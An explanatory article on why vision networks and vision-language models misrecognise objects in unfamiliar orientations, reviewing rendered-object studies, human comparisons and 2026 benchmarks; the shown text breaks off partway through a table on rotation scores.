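# When robots and scanners meet objects in orientations they were not trained on: homes, warehouses, airport baggage and military target recognition

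## What it means for an object's orientation to be missing from the training data

Object recognition is the part of computer vision that names the things in an image. Since about 2012 the usual tool has been the neural network, a program that learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. The examples are mostly photographs that people took for their own reasons. These photographs show chairs standing on their legs and mugs with the opening at the top. Robots, baggage scanners and military sensors have to recognise the same objects lying on their sides, end-on, upside down or from above. An object's orientation is how it is turned relative to the camera or other sensor. When an orientation is missing from the examples, a system may misname the object or fail to report it.

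### From an image to a label

To a computer, a photograph is a grid of whole numbers. Each pixel has three, between 0 and 255, for the amounts of red, green and blue, so an image 800 pixels wide and 600 high has 1.44 million numbers. According to the lecture slides for Stanford's computer vision course CS231n (2025), all the pixels change when the camera moves. Nothing in the raw numbers shows that two views of a mug are of the same mug.

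A network processes the numbers in many layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights and adds up the products, and the results become the inputs to the next layer. The last layer produces one score for every label the network has. In training, a procedure compares those scores with the label a person gave the picture and shifts the weights slightly to raise the right label's score. It repeats this many times across the whole collection. A standard final step, the softmax, turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1 by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. For example, scores of 4 for "mug", 2 for "bowl" and 1 for "kettle" become 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the system answers "mug" with a confidence of 0.84.

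The numbers add up to 1 whatever the picture shows. Even for a photograph of a shoe, a network with only those three labels will divide its confidence among mug, bowl and kettle. A high number does not always mean that the answer is probably right.

Gupta's *Recognition Problems in Vision and k-Nearest Neighbors* defines classification as assigning a whole image to one of a fixed set of categories. In detection, a system finds and names objects, putting a box around each instance of a class and attaching a confidence to every box. Pose estimation works out how an object lies. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-Based Object Pose Estimation*, distinguish systems that output three numbers (rotation only), six (rotation and position) and nine (rotation, position and size). "Pose" in that literature therefore often includes position, while "orientation" means rotation alone.

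These tasks are often done in sequence. *BOP Challenge 2024 on Model-Based and Model-Free 6D Object Pose Estimation* (Nguyen, Tyree and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public competition in which most recent methods first detect an object in the 2D image and then estimate its pose. If the detector misses the object, these methods can't estimate its pose.

### Three angles and a mug

An object's orientation is measured from a reference, usually its canonical pose, the upright, familiar view in which people generally photograph it. *ImageNet3D* (Ma, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) defines a canonical pose for each of 200 categories and records the orientation of more than 86,000 photographed objects as three angles of rotation from that pose. Azimuth is how far round the object the camera is, and elevation is how far above or below the object's level it is. In-plane rotation is a turn about the line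 of sight, as when a photographer tilts the camera sideways. Some objects need fewer than three angles. For example, *Every9D-22M* (Sommer, Akopyan and Kortylewski, 2026), which sets rules for everyday objects, treats a bottle as having a top but no front, so spinning it about its upright axis does not change its orientation.

A camera level with a mug on a table shows the mug's handle on the right. If the camera is turned on its side, the handle points up or down in the picture, but the same parts of the mug are visible. This is an in-plane rotation, and any photo editor can undo it.

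If the camera stays still and the mug turns until its handle points away, the handle disappears behind the body and the far side, perhaps with a printed logo, comes into view. If the mug tips towards the camera, the rim opens from a thin ellipse into a circle and the inside becomes visible. These are out-of-plane rotations. Rotating the first photograph can't reproduce them, because it doesn't show the surfaces they reveal. They can also hide the features that show which way an object faces. *Implicit-PDF* (Murphy, Esteves and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a mug whose handle is out of sight. A range of orientations then fits the image equally well, so even the best possible system could name the mug but not tell which way it faces.

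Most real turns combine in-plane and out-of-plane rotation. By Euler's rotation theorem, any change of orientation amounts to one turn about one axis, so the mix can be measured from the direction of that axis. In *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021) take a unit vector *e* along the axis and a unit vector *c* along the camera's line of sight and compute |*c* · *e*|. The result is 1 for a purely in-plane turn and 0 when the axis is at right angles to the line of sight. The distinction matters because networks handle one kind of rotation better than the other.

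### Turning the object or moving the camera

Turning the mug 30 degrees on its table gives the same outline as moving the camera 30 degrees around it in the opposite direction, but the rest of the picture differs. The lamp stays where it is, so turning the mug puts a different side in shadow, while moving the camera leaves the shadows on the mug unchanged. Tilting the camera also tilts the table and wall in the picture, which tilting the mug does not. Gravity also acts on the object, so a mug on its side rolls until the handle stops it, and the coffee runs out.

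*Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (Abbas and Deny, 2022) measured how the background affects recognition. Abbas and Deny placed computer models of 17 objects on background images and tested 38 networks on them, turning either the object alone or the whole picture. The weaker networks did better when the background stayed upright, while the strongest did better when it turned with the object. Abbas and Deny interpret this to mean that the mismatch between a tipped object and an upright background hurts strong networks. In support of this, only those strong networks became more accurate on unusual orientations when plain grey replaced the natural backgrounds. So "the object turned by 90 degrees" describes at least two different tests, and a network can rank well on one and worse on the other.

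People who collect images also have to choose between moving the camera and turning the object. The BOP competition supplies reference videos of both kinds. In one, the camera circles a motionless object, once with the object upright and once with it upside down, because the table hides the side resting on it. In the other, a pair of hands turns the object and covers part of it. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) varied the object's rotation, the camera viewpoint and the room separately. They asked paid workers to photograph household objects in 50 rotations, from 3 viewpoints and in 4 kinds of room, which makes 600 combinations. Some workers had to hold the objects and others propped them up, and they matched the requested rotation only to within about 20 degrees.

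### What photographs leave out

The training distribution is the range of images, with their typical views and backgrounds, from which a system learned. Most systems learn from images gathered from the web, which reflect the habits of the people who took them. *How useful is photo-realistic rendering for visual learning?* (2016) notes that photographers tend to choose canonical viewpoints, so training data contain too many of them. *Objaverse* (2022) gives the example of a television, which few people would photograph from the floor behind it. Barbu and colleagues point to motive, since sites such as Flickr hold the pictures that users wanted to share. *OOWL500* (2021) separates this "pose" bias from a "professional photography" bias and argues that both are hard to remove from images collected on the web. Its remedy was to photograph objects from a hovering drone, which allows control of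 the angle and adds some camera shake.

Photographers' habits affect the three angles differently. *Improving Annotation for 3D Pose Dataset of Fine-Grained Object Categories* (2018) examined sets of car and aircraft photographs and found that azimuth covers the full circle, while elevation and in-plane rotation stay close to 0 degrees because people take such pictures standing on the ground. Sommer and colleagues found something similar for a much wider range of objects. The camera directions in ImageNet3D and an older collection, Pascal3D+, cluster along the equator when plotted on a sphere around the object. Their own collection comes from videos in which people filmed all round an object, and it covers the sphere almost evenly. Even there, views from the front and from slightly above are a little too common. They attribute this to how objects rest, since bicycles stand upright and books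 lie with the cover facing up, so photographers' taste is evidently not the only cause.

A rough count shows how many orientations training data can miss. Steps of 15 degrees give 24 values of azimuth, 12 of elevation and 24 of in-plane rotation, or 6,912 cells for a single object. (The step is arbitrary. *Render for CNN* (2015) used 360, 180 and 360 steps, which multiply to 23.3 million.) Some of the 6,912 are near-duplicates. With the camera directly above the mug, walking round it and twisting the camera produce the same pictures, so azimuth and in-plane rotation become one angle. *Tracking the dynamics of translation and absolute orientation of a sphere* (2010), a work on turbulent flow, noted that evenly spaced angles sample such regions more densely with no gain in accuracy. Cells shrink with the cosine of the elevation, so the 6,912 are equivalent to about 4,400 full-sized ones. An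 evenly spread grid of similar fineness, from the series that Murphy and colleagues use, has 4,608 points.

MIT CSAIL's *Object-recognition dataset stumps the world's best vision models* describes a network learning to recognize a chair from hundreds to thousands of examples. Even if a thousand photographs each fell in a different cell, more than three quarters of the 4,400 cells would be empty, and real photographs are much less evenly spread. A collection that covers every azimuth but stays within 15 degrees of level in the other two angles fills 24 × 2 × 2 = 96 cells, about 2 percent of the total. An empty cell does not always cause a failure, since neighbouring orientations look alike and a symmetrical object looks the same in more than one orientation. But a robot that handles objects needs the whole range because, as *Learning Orientation Distributions for Object Pose Estimation* (2020)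 notes, the objects may turn up in any orientation.

The bias's effect on accuracy is harder to measure. Sommer and colleagues trained one pose-estimation network on several collections in turn. After training on ImageNet3D, it came within 30 degrees of the true orientation for 58.6 percent of ImageNet3D's own test images, but for only 4.2 percent in HANDAL, a collection of tools and utensils, and 10.2 percent in their new collection. (Accepting equivalent orientations of symmetrical objects raises the two low figures to 10.0 and 28.0 percent.) They attribute the drop to ImageNet3D's narrow range of viewpoints. That is probably part of the cause, but the same network trained on HANDAL, whose views cover a hemisphere evenly, scored 64.7 percent on HANDAL and 3.4 percent on ImageNet3D. HANDAL has only 17 categories, so unfamiliar objects must account for much of that drop, and they may account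 for some of the drop after training on ImageNet3D.

### Unseen orientations and other kinds of novelty

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it falls outside the training distribution. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines this as a difference in the joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y between training and test. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the right answer for any given input, P(Y|X), stays the same, just as a mug is still a mug when it is upside down. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines semantic shift as a case where the test involves labels that were not in the training data.

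An unseen orientation is a covariate shift, but so are an unfamiliar kitchen, a dark room and a smeared lens. Calling a failure a covariate shift therefore does not identify its cause. An investigator can find the cause only with a test that changes one thing at a time. Cooper and colleagues trained networks on some model airplanes from every side and on others in a narrow set of orientations, then tested the networks on the second group in the orientations they had held back. Because the networks had already seen these airplanes, only the orientation was new.

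Tests of unseen objects need the same care. *Learning Decomposed Visibility for Efficient Active Exploration of Cluttered Scenes* (2026), a robotics study, tested a bowl and a mug excluded from training while keeping the clutter in the scene about the same. A separate test stretched or squashed familiar objects by up to 20 percent along each axis. Detectors can perform much worse on unfamiliar objects. In the BOP results, the best 2024 detector for objects absent from training scored 52.0 on average precision (a measure that penalises both missed and invented objects), against 79.8 for the best 2023 detector that had trained on its targets. This comparison concerns new objects, so it is not evidence about orientation.

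An unfamiliar orientation is different from an adversarial attack, in which someone computes a change to an image, often one too slight for a person to notice, that makes the network give a wrong answer. Objects can end up in unfamiliar orientations without an attacker, as when a chair falls over in a kitchen, although *OOWL500* treats pose and camera shake as things an attacker could vary. Unfamiliar orientations also differ from accidental distortions such as blur and noise. Abbas and Deny point out that these distortions mostly disturb texture, whereas turning an object rearranges the whole image.

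Failures outside the laboratory usually combine several of these. A mug on its side in a sink is in an unusual orientation and an unusual place, half covered in foam, and its design may not appear in the training photographs. To attribute a failure to the orientation, a tester would need a picture of the same mug standing upright in the same sink. The tester would also need to know something about the training images, and outsiders seldom do for vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. Lin and colleagues note that most mainstream models of this kind are either closed or open only in their parameters. A claim that an orientation was missing from such a model's training data is therefore an inference from the model's behaviour.

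### Misses and false alarms

A detector reports only the boxes whose confidence passes a threshold set by its operator. If the threshold is 0.5, a mug on its side that scores 0.4 goes unreported, which is a miss, or false negative. A coffee tin that scores 0.6 as a mug is reported as one, which is a false alarm, or false positive. With the threshold lowered to 0.3, the detector reports the tipped mug but also mistakes more tins for mugs. An unfamiliar orientation can cause either error. If the detector gives an object the wrong name, it makes both errors at once, because it misses the object that is there and reports one that isn't.

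Objects can appear in any orientation in all four settings, for different reasons. Household robots work around things that people drop, knock over and pile up. Warehouse robots reach for goods that have fallen or been pushed onto a shelf in any position. Liu and colleagues describe a data set made for this task, with 10,368 images of 24 kinds of product in varied poses. Airport scanners inspect bags that passengers packed as they liked, so a knife may lie flat to the beam or edge-on. Automated target recognition (ATR), software that finds and names military objects in sensor data, often works from aircraft, which can approach a parked vehicle from any compass direction and at many depression angles (how steeply the sensor points down at the ground).

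## Rendered objects in random poses: how far recognition falls, for networks and for people

Photographs of real objects seldom come in pairs that differ only in orientation. A photograph of an overturned bus, for example, usually also shows damage and emergency services. A 3D renderer avoids this problem by drawing a computer model of an object from settings for its position and orientation, the light, the background and the camera. A researcher can change one setting at a time and know the right label for every picture.

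### Searching for poses that fool a network

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, used rendered objects to look for recognition failures. They bought about 100 3D models and kept the 30 best. Twenty were vehicles and the rest were things a driver might meet, such as a traffic light, a park bench and a German shepherd. Every object belonged to one of the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs used to train many networks. The main network in the study was Inception-v3, which Google had trained on ImageNet. They first tested it on upright objects, turned about the vertical axis in 30-degree steps at three distances. It classified 83.2 percent of these views correctly, compared with 77.5 percent of ImageNet photographs, so the rendering itself did not hinder recognition.

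For the main test, Alcorn and colleagues rendered objects on a plain background, choosing three rotation angles at random from the full circle, along with a random position in the frame and a random distance from the camera. For the median object, Inception-v3 gave the right label in 3.09 percent of the pictures. They conclude that networks misclassify 97 percent of an object's pose space.

That number doesn't measure the effect of rotation alone. "Pose" here includes position, and only the object's centre had to fall inside the frame, so many pictures showed an object that was far away or partly cut off. The correct answers clustered where the object was close to the camera.

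A follow-up test isolated rotation better and found that rotation alone was usually enough to make this network fail. For each object, the team took 100 poses that the network had named correctly and changed one setting at a time, trying 100 random values for each. New values of pitch and roll, the two angles that tip an object over, caused errors 83 and 81 percent of the time, and new values of yaw, the turn about the vertical axis, did so 69 percent of the time. The error rate was 81 percent for changes in distance, 42 percent for shifts across the picture and 49 percent for shifts up or down. Small turns were sometimes enough, and the smallest change of pitch that caused an error was typically 8 degrees. But that figure is for the nearest failure in 100 tries, and the starting poses came from the few that the network got right, so many of them were probably close to a failure already.

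The network's median confidence was 0.41 when it was right and 0.21 when it was wrong, so a system that rejected low-confidence answers would avoid many of the errors, but not all of them. When the network was wrong with a confidence of 0.7 or more, its answers for the 30 objects still included 797 of the 1,000 possible labels.

The 3.09 percent comes from random draws, but Alcorn and colleagues also searched for settings that would produce a particular wrong label. They chose labels that the network had already often given the object in the random draws. They changed each setting slightly to see whether the chosen label's score rose, moved all the settings in the direction that raised it, and repeated this 100 times. For a typical pairing of object and label, the search produced the chosen label in 92 percent of trials, against 78 percent for random tries. This is an adversarial attack,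 but failures are so common in random poses that an attacker would hardly need the search.

The team then checked whether other networks failed on the same pictures. Two other ImageNet networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, misnamed 99.9 and 99.4 percent of the poses that Inception-v3 had misnamed with high confidence. AlexNet's result shows very little, because it got 99.67 percent of random poses wrong anyway. YOLOv3, a detector trained on a different collection of photographs, provides better evidence. On the 13 objects it could be expected to know, it correctly labelled 81.0 percent of the pictures Inception-v3 had got right but only 24.5 percent of those Inception-v3 had got wrong. Its results varied widely by object. It recognised 0.3 percent of the school bus's difficult poses but 70 percent of those of a pair of jeans, for which the expected answer was "person".

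Alcorn and colleagues also collected 150 photographs from the internet that Inception-v3 had misnamed, and posed their computer models to match. The network misnamed 98.3 percent of the renders that matched photographs with unusual views, and about 55 percent of those that matched ordinary-looking photographs. The difference suggests that unusual views caused many of the errors in the first group, in the photographs as well as the renders.

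Adding the difficult poses to AlexNet's training images mostly taught it what the particular objects in those images look like from other sides. After retraining, its error rate on random poses of the 30 objects fell from 99.67 to 6.7 percent. For seven other objects from the same categories, which the team had kept out of training, it fell only from 99.8 to 89.2 percent.

### Turning about one axis at a time

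Abbas and Deny kept position and distance fixed in their main test. They turned each of 17 objects about one axis at a time against three backgrounds, producing 27,540 pictures. Their baseline was pictures within 10 degrees of upright, and they chose only objects that ResNet-50 named correctly more than 90 percent of the time in that range. On larger turns, the accuracy of the 38 networks fell by an average of 29.5 percentage points, with drops ranging from 14.5 to 45.5 points.

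Accuracy was lowest near 90 degrees. One likely reason is that an upside-down object often keeps much of its outline, while a quarter turn can point its long axis at the camera and hide most of the object. Cooper and colleagues, whose airplane experiment appeared above, mapped this kind of pattern across all orientations. Most networks were slightly less accurate on out-of-plane turns than on in-plane ones.

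The amount of training data mattered more than the design of the network. Networks trained only on ImageNet's roughly one million images did worst, those trained on a larger version of ImageNet did better, and the best were trained on 300 million images or more. But the extra data helped only if the network was large enough to use them. EfficientNet-L2, with 480 million adjustable weights, had the smallest drop, while a version with 66 million weights, trained by the same method on the same images, did no better than many networks trained on far fewer images. SWAG, a network trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, still did worse than EfficientNet-L2. Abbas and Deny point out that EfficientNet-L2's training included artificially rotated and sheared copies of its images, while SWAG's included only cropped and mirrored ones.

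An average drop of 29.5 points is much less severe than failure on 97 percent of poses. Part of the difference arises because Inception-v3 was older than most of the 38 networks. Much of the rest comes from combining difficulties. When Abbas and Deny turned the objects about all three axes at once, accuracy fell by a further 6 to 16.5 points. When they also changed the object's size, accuracy was between 24.5 and 78.2 points below the upright score. For most networks, multiplying accuracy on rotated pictures by accuracy on rescaled pictures predicted these combined losses. A network that names 80 percent of turned objects and 70 percent of resized ones should name about 56 percent of objects that are both turned and resized. In a home or a warehouse, where an object may be tipped over, far away and partly hidden at once, moderate losses from each cause can therefore combine into a large one.

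These pictures were still synthetic, so Abbas and Deny ran the same networks on about 10,000 frames from videos in which people had walked around real objects of ten kinds. Accuracy was 5.2 points lower than on photographs of the same kinds of object in their usual views, though four networks with very large training sets did almost equally well on both. The loss was much smaller than on the rendered pictures, but the test was also milder, because walking around a bench shows its back and sides without ever showing it tipped over. ObjectNet, in which workers turned real household objects by hand, comes closer to the rendered test. The 29.5-point loss on the rendered pictures applies when every angle is equally common. Where most things stand upright most of the time, average accuracy would fall far less, and the errors would be on the few things that had been knocked over.

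A person would have made some of these mistakes too. EfficientNet-L2 mistook a hammerhead shark for another kind of shark when its head was out of sight. It also mistook a tank turned by 90 degrees for a shield, and a cannon for a harp. Abbas and Deny judged by eye that a person would avoid many such mistakes, but they did not test any people.

### People and networks on the same pictures

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, rendered computer models of 51 kinds of object in 180 random rotations each and gave the pictures to the network EfficientNet-L2. For each object they kept an upright view, a rotated view that the network had named correctly and, if there was one, a rotated view that it had got wrong. The network named six objects correctly in all 180 rotations, so the final set had 147 pictures, 51 upright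 and 96 rotated.

Each picture came with two labels, one right and one wrong. If EfficientNet-L2 had misclassified the picture, the wrong label was the one it had given. Otherwise, the wrong label was usually the network's second-ranked label. The five vision networks in the test answered with whichever of the two labels they scored higher. The vision-language models received the picture and a written question containing both labels.

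The human observers were 24 Finnish students. Twelve saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and the other twelve for 150 milliseconds. Half a second of flickering coloured noise followed to interrupt the brain's processing of the picture, and then the two labels appeared. No one saw the same object in more than one pose. Afterwards they saw the same pictures again with no time limit, and took about two seconds over each. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would score 50.

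| Observer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0 | 96.6 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| SigLIP | 98.0 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4 (vision preview) | 100 | 79.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
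| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2 | 45.8 |

With enough time, people named rotated objects as well as upright ones, while the accuracy of the five vision networks fell by more than 30 percentage points. Because a guess is right half the time, this drop understates how much recognition fell. An observer who recognises a third of the pictures and guesses at the rest will score about 67 percent.

The test exaggerates the gap between networks and people because one network's errors decided which pictures went into it. EfficientNet-L2 had misclassified nearly half of the rotated pictures, and the five vision networks tested, which did not include EfficientNet-L2, largely shared its weaknesses. They averaged 80.0 percent on the rotated pictures it had got right and 54.2 percent, close to guessing, on those it had got wrong. According to Ollikka and colleagues, EfficientNet-L2 fails on about 14.5 percent of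 random poses. If the difficult pictures made up that share of the test, the networks' average would be about 76 percent. But there was a gap even on the pictures EfficientNet-L2 had got right, where the best of the five networks scored 82 percent and people with no time limit scored nearly 100.

The pictures were also synthetic and had no backgrounds, which might have lowered the scores of networks trained on photographs. The high upright scores are evidence against this, as is a further check in which the five networks scored between 91.1 and 100 percent on objects within 10 degrees of upright. The missing background is still a difference from real use, where a kitchen can help an observer recognise a pan. Backgrounds can also mislead, since the strongest networks in Abbas and Deny's study did worse when a turned object stood in an upright scene. Ollikka and colleagues deliberately left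 the background out so that only the rotation could explain a change in score.

Choosing between two labels is easier than naming an object unprompted, and it may help people more than networks. Someone who can't make sense of a picture may see the word "stretcher" and then find the stretcher in it. A vision network gives each label the same score whatever the choices are. Vision-language models receive the choices along with the picture, which may be one reason most of them beat the vision networks. Their accuracy also depended somewhat on the wording of the question. On the difficult rotated pictures, Gemini scored 95 percent with the main wording and 91 percent with another, while GPT-4o scored 76 and 78 percent.

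Claude 3 Opus scored lowest of the vision-language models, at 45.8 percent, or 44 of 96 pictures, which is consistent with guessing. Answers outside the two options counted as wrong, which could also have lowered its score. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored highest, at 97.7 percent, matching people with unlimited time. However, the computer models used to render the objects came from a public website, and Ollikka and colleagues note that Gemini's training data may have included them. They also suggest that Gemini may have seen more images, or more rotated objects. Google has published too little about the training to settle the question.

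### What people do with the extra time

When people saw rotated objects for 40 milliseconds, they recognized them about as well as the vision networks did. Their score rose by almost 19 points with 150 milliseconds of viewing and by another 10 with no time limit. They needed far less time for upright objects, scoring 98.0 percent at 150 milliseconds. This fits a 1985 finding by the psychologist Pierre Jolicoeur that people take longer to name a sketch the further it is turned from upright.

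Ollikka and colleagues discuss several possible reasons why people recognize objects better with more viewing time. For roughly the first 80 milliseconds, signals pass mainly in one direction through the brain's visual areas. After that, later areas send signals back to earlier ones, and the flickering noise would cut this exchange short in the 40-millisecond test. The brain may also need time to collect enough evidence from a noisy signal. Eye movements from one part of the object to another could explain some of the gain with unlimited time, but they start too late to explain the improvement between 40 and 150 milliseconds. A feed-forward network, in which signals pass once from the first layer to the last, takes the same number of steps for every picture, so it cannot spend longer on a hard one.

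Similar scores do not show that hurried people and networks see in the same way, since two observers can each get 70 percent right on quite different pictures. Ollikka and colleagues therefore measured error consistency, which is how far two observers succeed and fail on the same pictures beyond what chance would produce. If the observers' accuracies are *p* and *q*, chance alone makes them both right or both wrong on a share *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) of the pictures. The measure is then

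κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two observers who are each right 70 percent of the time should, by chance, both be right on 49 percent of pictures and both be wrong on 9 percent, so they should agree on 58 percent. κ is 0 if they agree on 58 percent, 0.5 if they agree on 79 percent, and 1 if they agree on every picture.

The five networks' errors were significantly more consistent with one another than with those of people who had seen the pictures for 40 milliseconds. Part of this difference comes from how the pictures were chosen, which mixed ones that networks find easy with ones they find hard. The human data were also noisy, because they pooled three people's answers to cover each full set of rotated pictures. Still, a separate result is consistent with this finding. At every viewing time, people did about equally well on the pictures that EfficientNet-L2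 had got right and those it had got wrong, while the vision networks' accuracy differed by 26 points between the two groups.

Individual pictures suggest what the difference might be. All five networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its thin legs look like matches, while most people recognized it from its overall shape. Most people misidentified a jellyfish shown briefly from an odd angle, but the networks got it right, possibly because they picked up the pattern on its surface. Ollikka and colleagues conclude that people rely more on structure and networks more on details. They add that a proper test would have to vary an object's texture and structure separately.

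A network trained differently can match people on a related task. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, tested VGGT, a network trained on sets of pictures of the same scene taken from different places. It learned to estimate where each camera had been and how far away each surface was. In the test, two pictures showed one object from different viewpoints, a third showed a different object, and the observer had to find the odd one out. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfection 100, VGGT scored 83.0 and people 78.9, a difference that could be due to chance. DINOv2, a network trained on unrelated single images, scored 28.5.

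VGGT starts from DINOv2's output, so its advantage probably comes from its further training on many views. Part of it may come from the scoring, since Bonnen and colleagues used VGGT's own confidence to find the odd picture but a simple similarity measure for DINOv2. Matching shapes is a different task from naming them, but a network that can match two views of the same object has solved part of the problem that the vision networks failed to solve.

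### Models in 2026

The vision-language models in the table date from 2023 and 2024, and their scores are no longer current. By November 2026 the same companies offered Gemini 4, GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2. The more recent tests discussed here do not measure how well these models name objects tipped out of plane, so any estimate has to be based on related tasks.

In the closest of these, *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) showed models two pictures and asked whether an in-plane rotation of 90, 180 or 270 degrees could turn the first into the second. With photographs, when the second picture was a rotated copy of the first, GPT-5.2 recognised this 99.0 percent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85.3 percent. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and Qwen3-VL-30B, scored 55.3 and 29.2 percent. None of the four ever accepted a rotated copy of a different photograph,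 so the open models' low scores partly reflect a habit of answering "no". Models did better when asked whether two images contained the same object, so recognising an object and recognising its rotation are evidently separate abilities. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) likewise found that models can tell that an object has turned but struggle to judge by how much.

Smaller open models show a clearer loss when asked directly about turned pictures. In *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked nine of them what they saw in 68 images, first as originally presented and then turned 180 degrees. The models answered 56 to 75 percent correctly for the original view and 41 to 59 percent for the turned one. However, the researchers had picked images whose meaning can change when they are turned, so the second question often had a different right answer and may have been harder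 for that reason alone.

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) used more ordinary pictures and general questions about them. Flipping the pictures top to bottom lowered the accuracy of nine open models by 10.3 points on average, from a starting level of 85 to 91 percent. Most kinds of heavy blur, noise or bad weather lowered it less. But the flip also mirrors the picture, reversing any writing in it. Mirroring left to right, which keeps everything upright, lowered accuracy by 6.9 points on its own, so being upside down probably accounts for only part of the loss.

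Together with the Gemini scores from 2024, these results suggest that the strongest models now recognise common objects in clear pictures in most orientations, and that small open models still lose accuracy. There is less evidence on how the strongest models handle out-of-plane turns, which the 2026 tests mostly leave out, and less still for cluttered scenes, where the object is small or partly hidden.

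Broader tests show that even the best models still make elementary visual mistakes. *HumanSightBench* (2026) covers 21 visual abilities. On 16 percent of its 2,876 items, all eight models first tested failed all three attempts. The models did worst at counting. GPT-6 Astra, added later, had the sole highest score in 11 of the 21 abilities.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently models answer easy questions correctly. The Google team wrote 136 questions and three close variants of each, 544 in all, 316 of them with an image. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. The team also counted how many groups of four questions each model solved, which required answering every version correctly four times in a row. By this standard the five averaged 85.8 percent, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached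 92.4 percent.

Small changes to a picture or question could greatly change how many models failed. In one group of four variants about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three caused hardly any errors. Inception-v3 similarly stopped recognizing an object after a small tilt, although none of the exam's 20 categories tests the naming of rotated objects.

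Errors of visual perception made up 73 percent of the wrong answers. The most common was misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, at 31 percent, followed by miscounting, at 23 percent. An AI model sorted the errors, and a second model found almost the same share for perception. The team filtered the questions, as with the pictures chosen with EfficientNet-L2, and kept only those that at least one model had already failed, so the scores do not measure how often models err on everyday images.

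A person working alone answered 90.8 percent of the final original questions correctly, a lower score than the best models got on the whole exam. Across all the questions the team had drafted, people were most accurate on the visual ones. The 18 models were least accurate on visual questions, averaging 83 percent on those in the final exam, compared with 98 percent on questions about mathematics and following rules.

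Extra reasoning did little to close that gap. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its consistency score rose by 42.4 points on the mathematical questions but only 3.1 on the visual ones. People had gained 29 points on rotated objects when given unlimited time instead of 40 milliseconds, but they were still looking at the picture while they thought.

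## Which unseen orientations a network can handle, and why

An average over all orientations doesn't show which turns cause the errors. A network that recognises 60 percent of randomly turned objects may be slightly unreliable at every orientation, or reliable at some and useless at others. Anyone trying to fix the problem with better training needs to know which is true. Cooper and colleagues, whose measure of in-plane turning appeared above, therefore recorded accuracy separately for each part of the range of orientations.

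### Fifty airplanes, some seen from every side

The task was to tell 50 individual airplanes apart, so random guessing would be right 2 percent of the time. In each experiment, a network trained on 10 to 40 of the airplanes in every orientation and on the rest only in a narrow band of orientations. In one band, the airplane turned all the way round one axis but stayed within about 6 degrees of a fixed angle on the second axis and 14 degrees on the third. Each airplane had 4,000 images regardless of how many orientations they covered, so changing the number of fully seen airplanes changed the variety of the training data but not the amount.

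After training, the networks were right almost every time on new images in orientations they had trained on. Cooper and colleagues then tested them on the partly seen airplanes in orientations outside the band. They repeated the experiment with 50 cars and with 50 Shepard-Metzler objects, branching cube figures that psychologists use to study mental rotation. Most runs used ResNet-18, a small standard network, and three other designs gave similar results.

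The team mapped the results on a cube whose three axes represent the three angles of rotation. They divided the cube into small cells, computed the accuracy in each, and averaged along one axis to get a flat image in which brighter cells mean higher accuracy.

Accuracy is highest in the band of trained orientations and fades gradually around it. It is also high at some orientations far from the band, which in one map form a bright figure 8 around two dark holes. The bright cells are mostly views that look like a trained view rotated within the picture, while the holes are views that show other sides of the airplane. In another experiment, the band lay in a hole, so training included the partly seen airplanes only from the front. The pattern reversed, and the network also recognised those airplanes from behind, where the outline is nearly the same.

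Raising the number of fully seen airplanes improved accuracy in the figure 8 but did little in the holes, where accuracy stayed at or below chance. It probably fell below chance because the network had seen only the fully seen airplanes in those orientations, so it gave one of their names.

This split is much sharper than the one Abbas and Deny found, where most networks did only slightly worse on out-of-plane turns than on in-plane ones. Two differences between the tests probably explain this. Abbas and Deny's networks had been trained on large photo collections, which show most kinds of object from several sides, so fewer orientations were completely missing. Those networks also had to name only the object's category. A tail fin may be enough to recognise an object as an airliner from many directions, but not to distinguish that airliner from 49 others.

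### Predicting the map from the angle and the axis

Cooper and colleagues then tried to predict the maps from geometry alone. Any tested orientation differs from a trained one by a single turn, with an angle φ between 0 and 180 degrees and an axis *e*. With *c* for the camera's line of sight, the formula uses two scores:

*A* = 1 − φ/180°

*E* = |*c* · *e*|

*A* measures how close the new orientation is to the trained one, and *E* measures how close the turn between them is to an in-plane rotation. When there are many trained orientations, each score is the highest value over all of them. The table gives the scores for three turns from a single trained view when the camera is level with the object.

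| Turn from the trained view | *A* | *E* |
|---|---|---|
| 20 degrees about the vertical | 0.89 | 0 |
| 90 degrees about the vertical | 0.5 | 0 |
| 180 degrees in the image plane | 0 | 1 |

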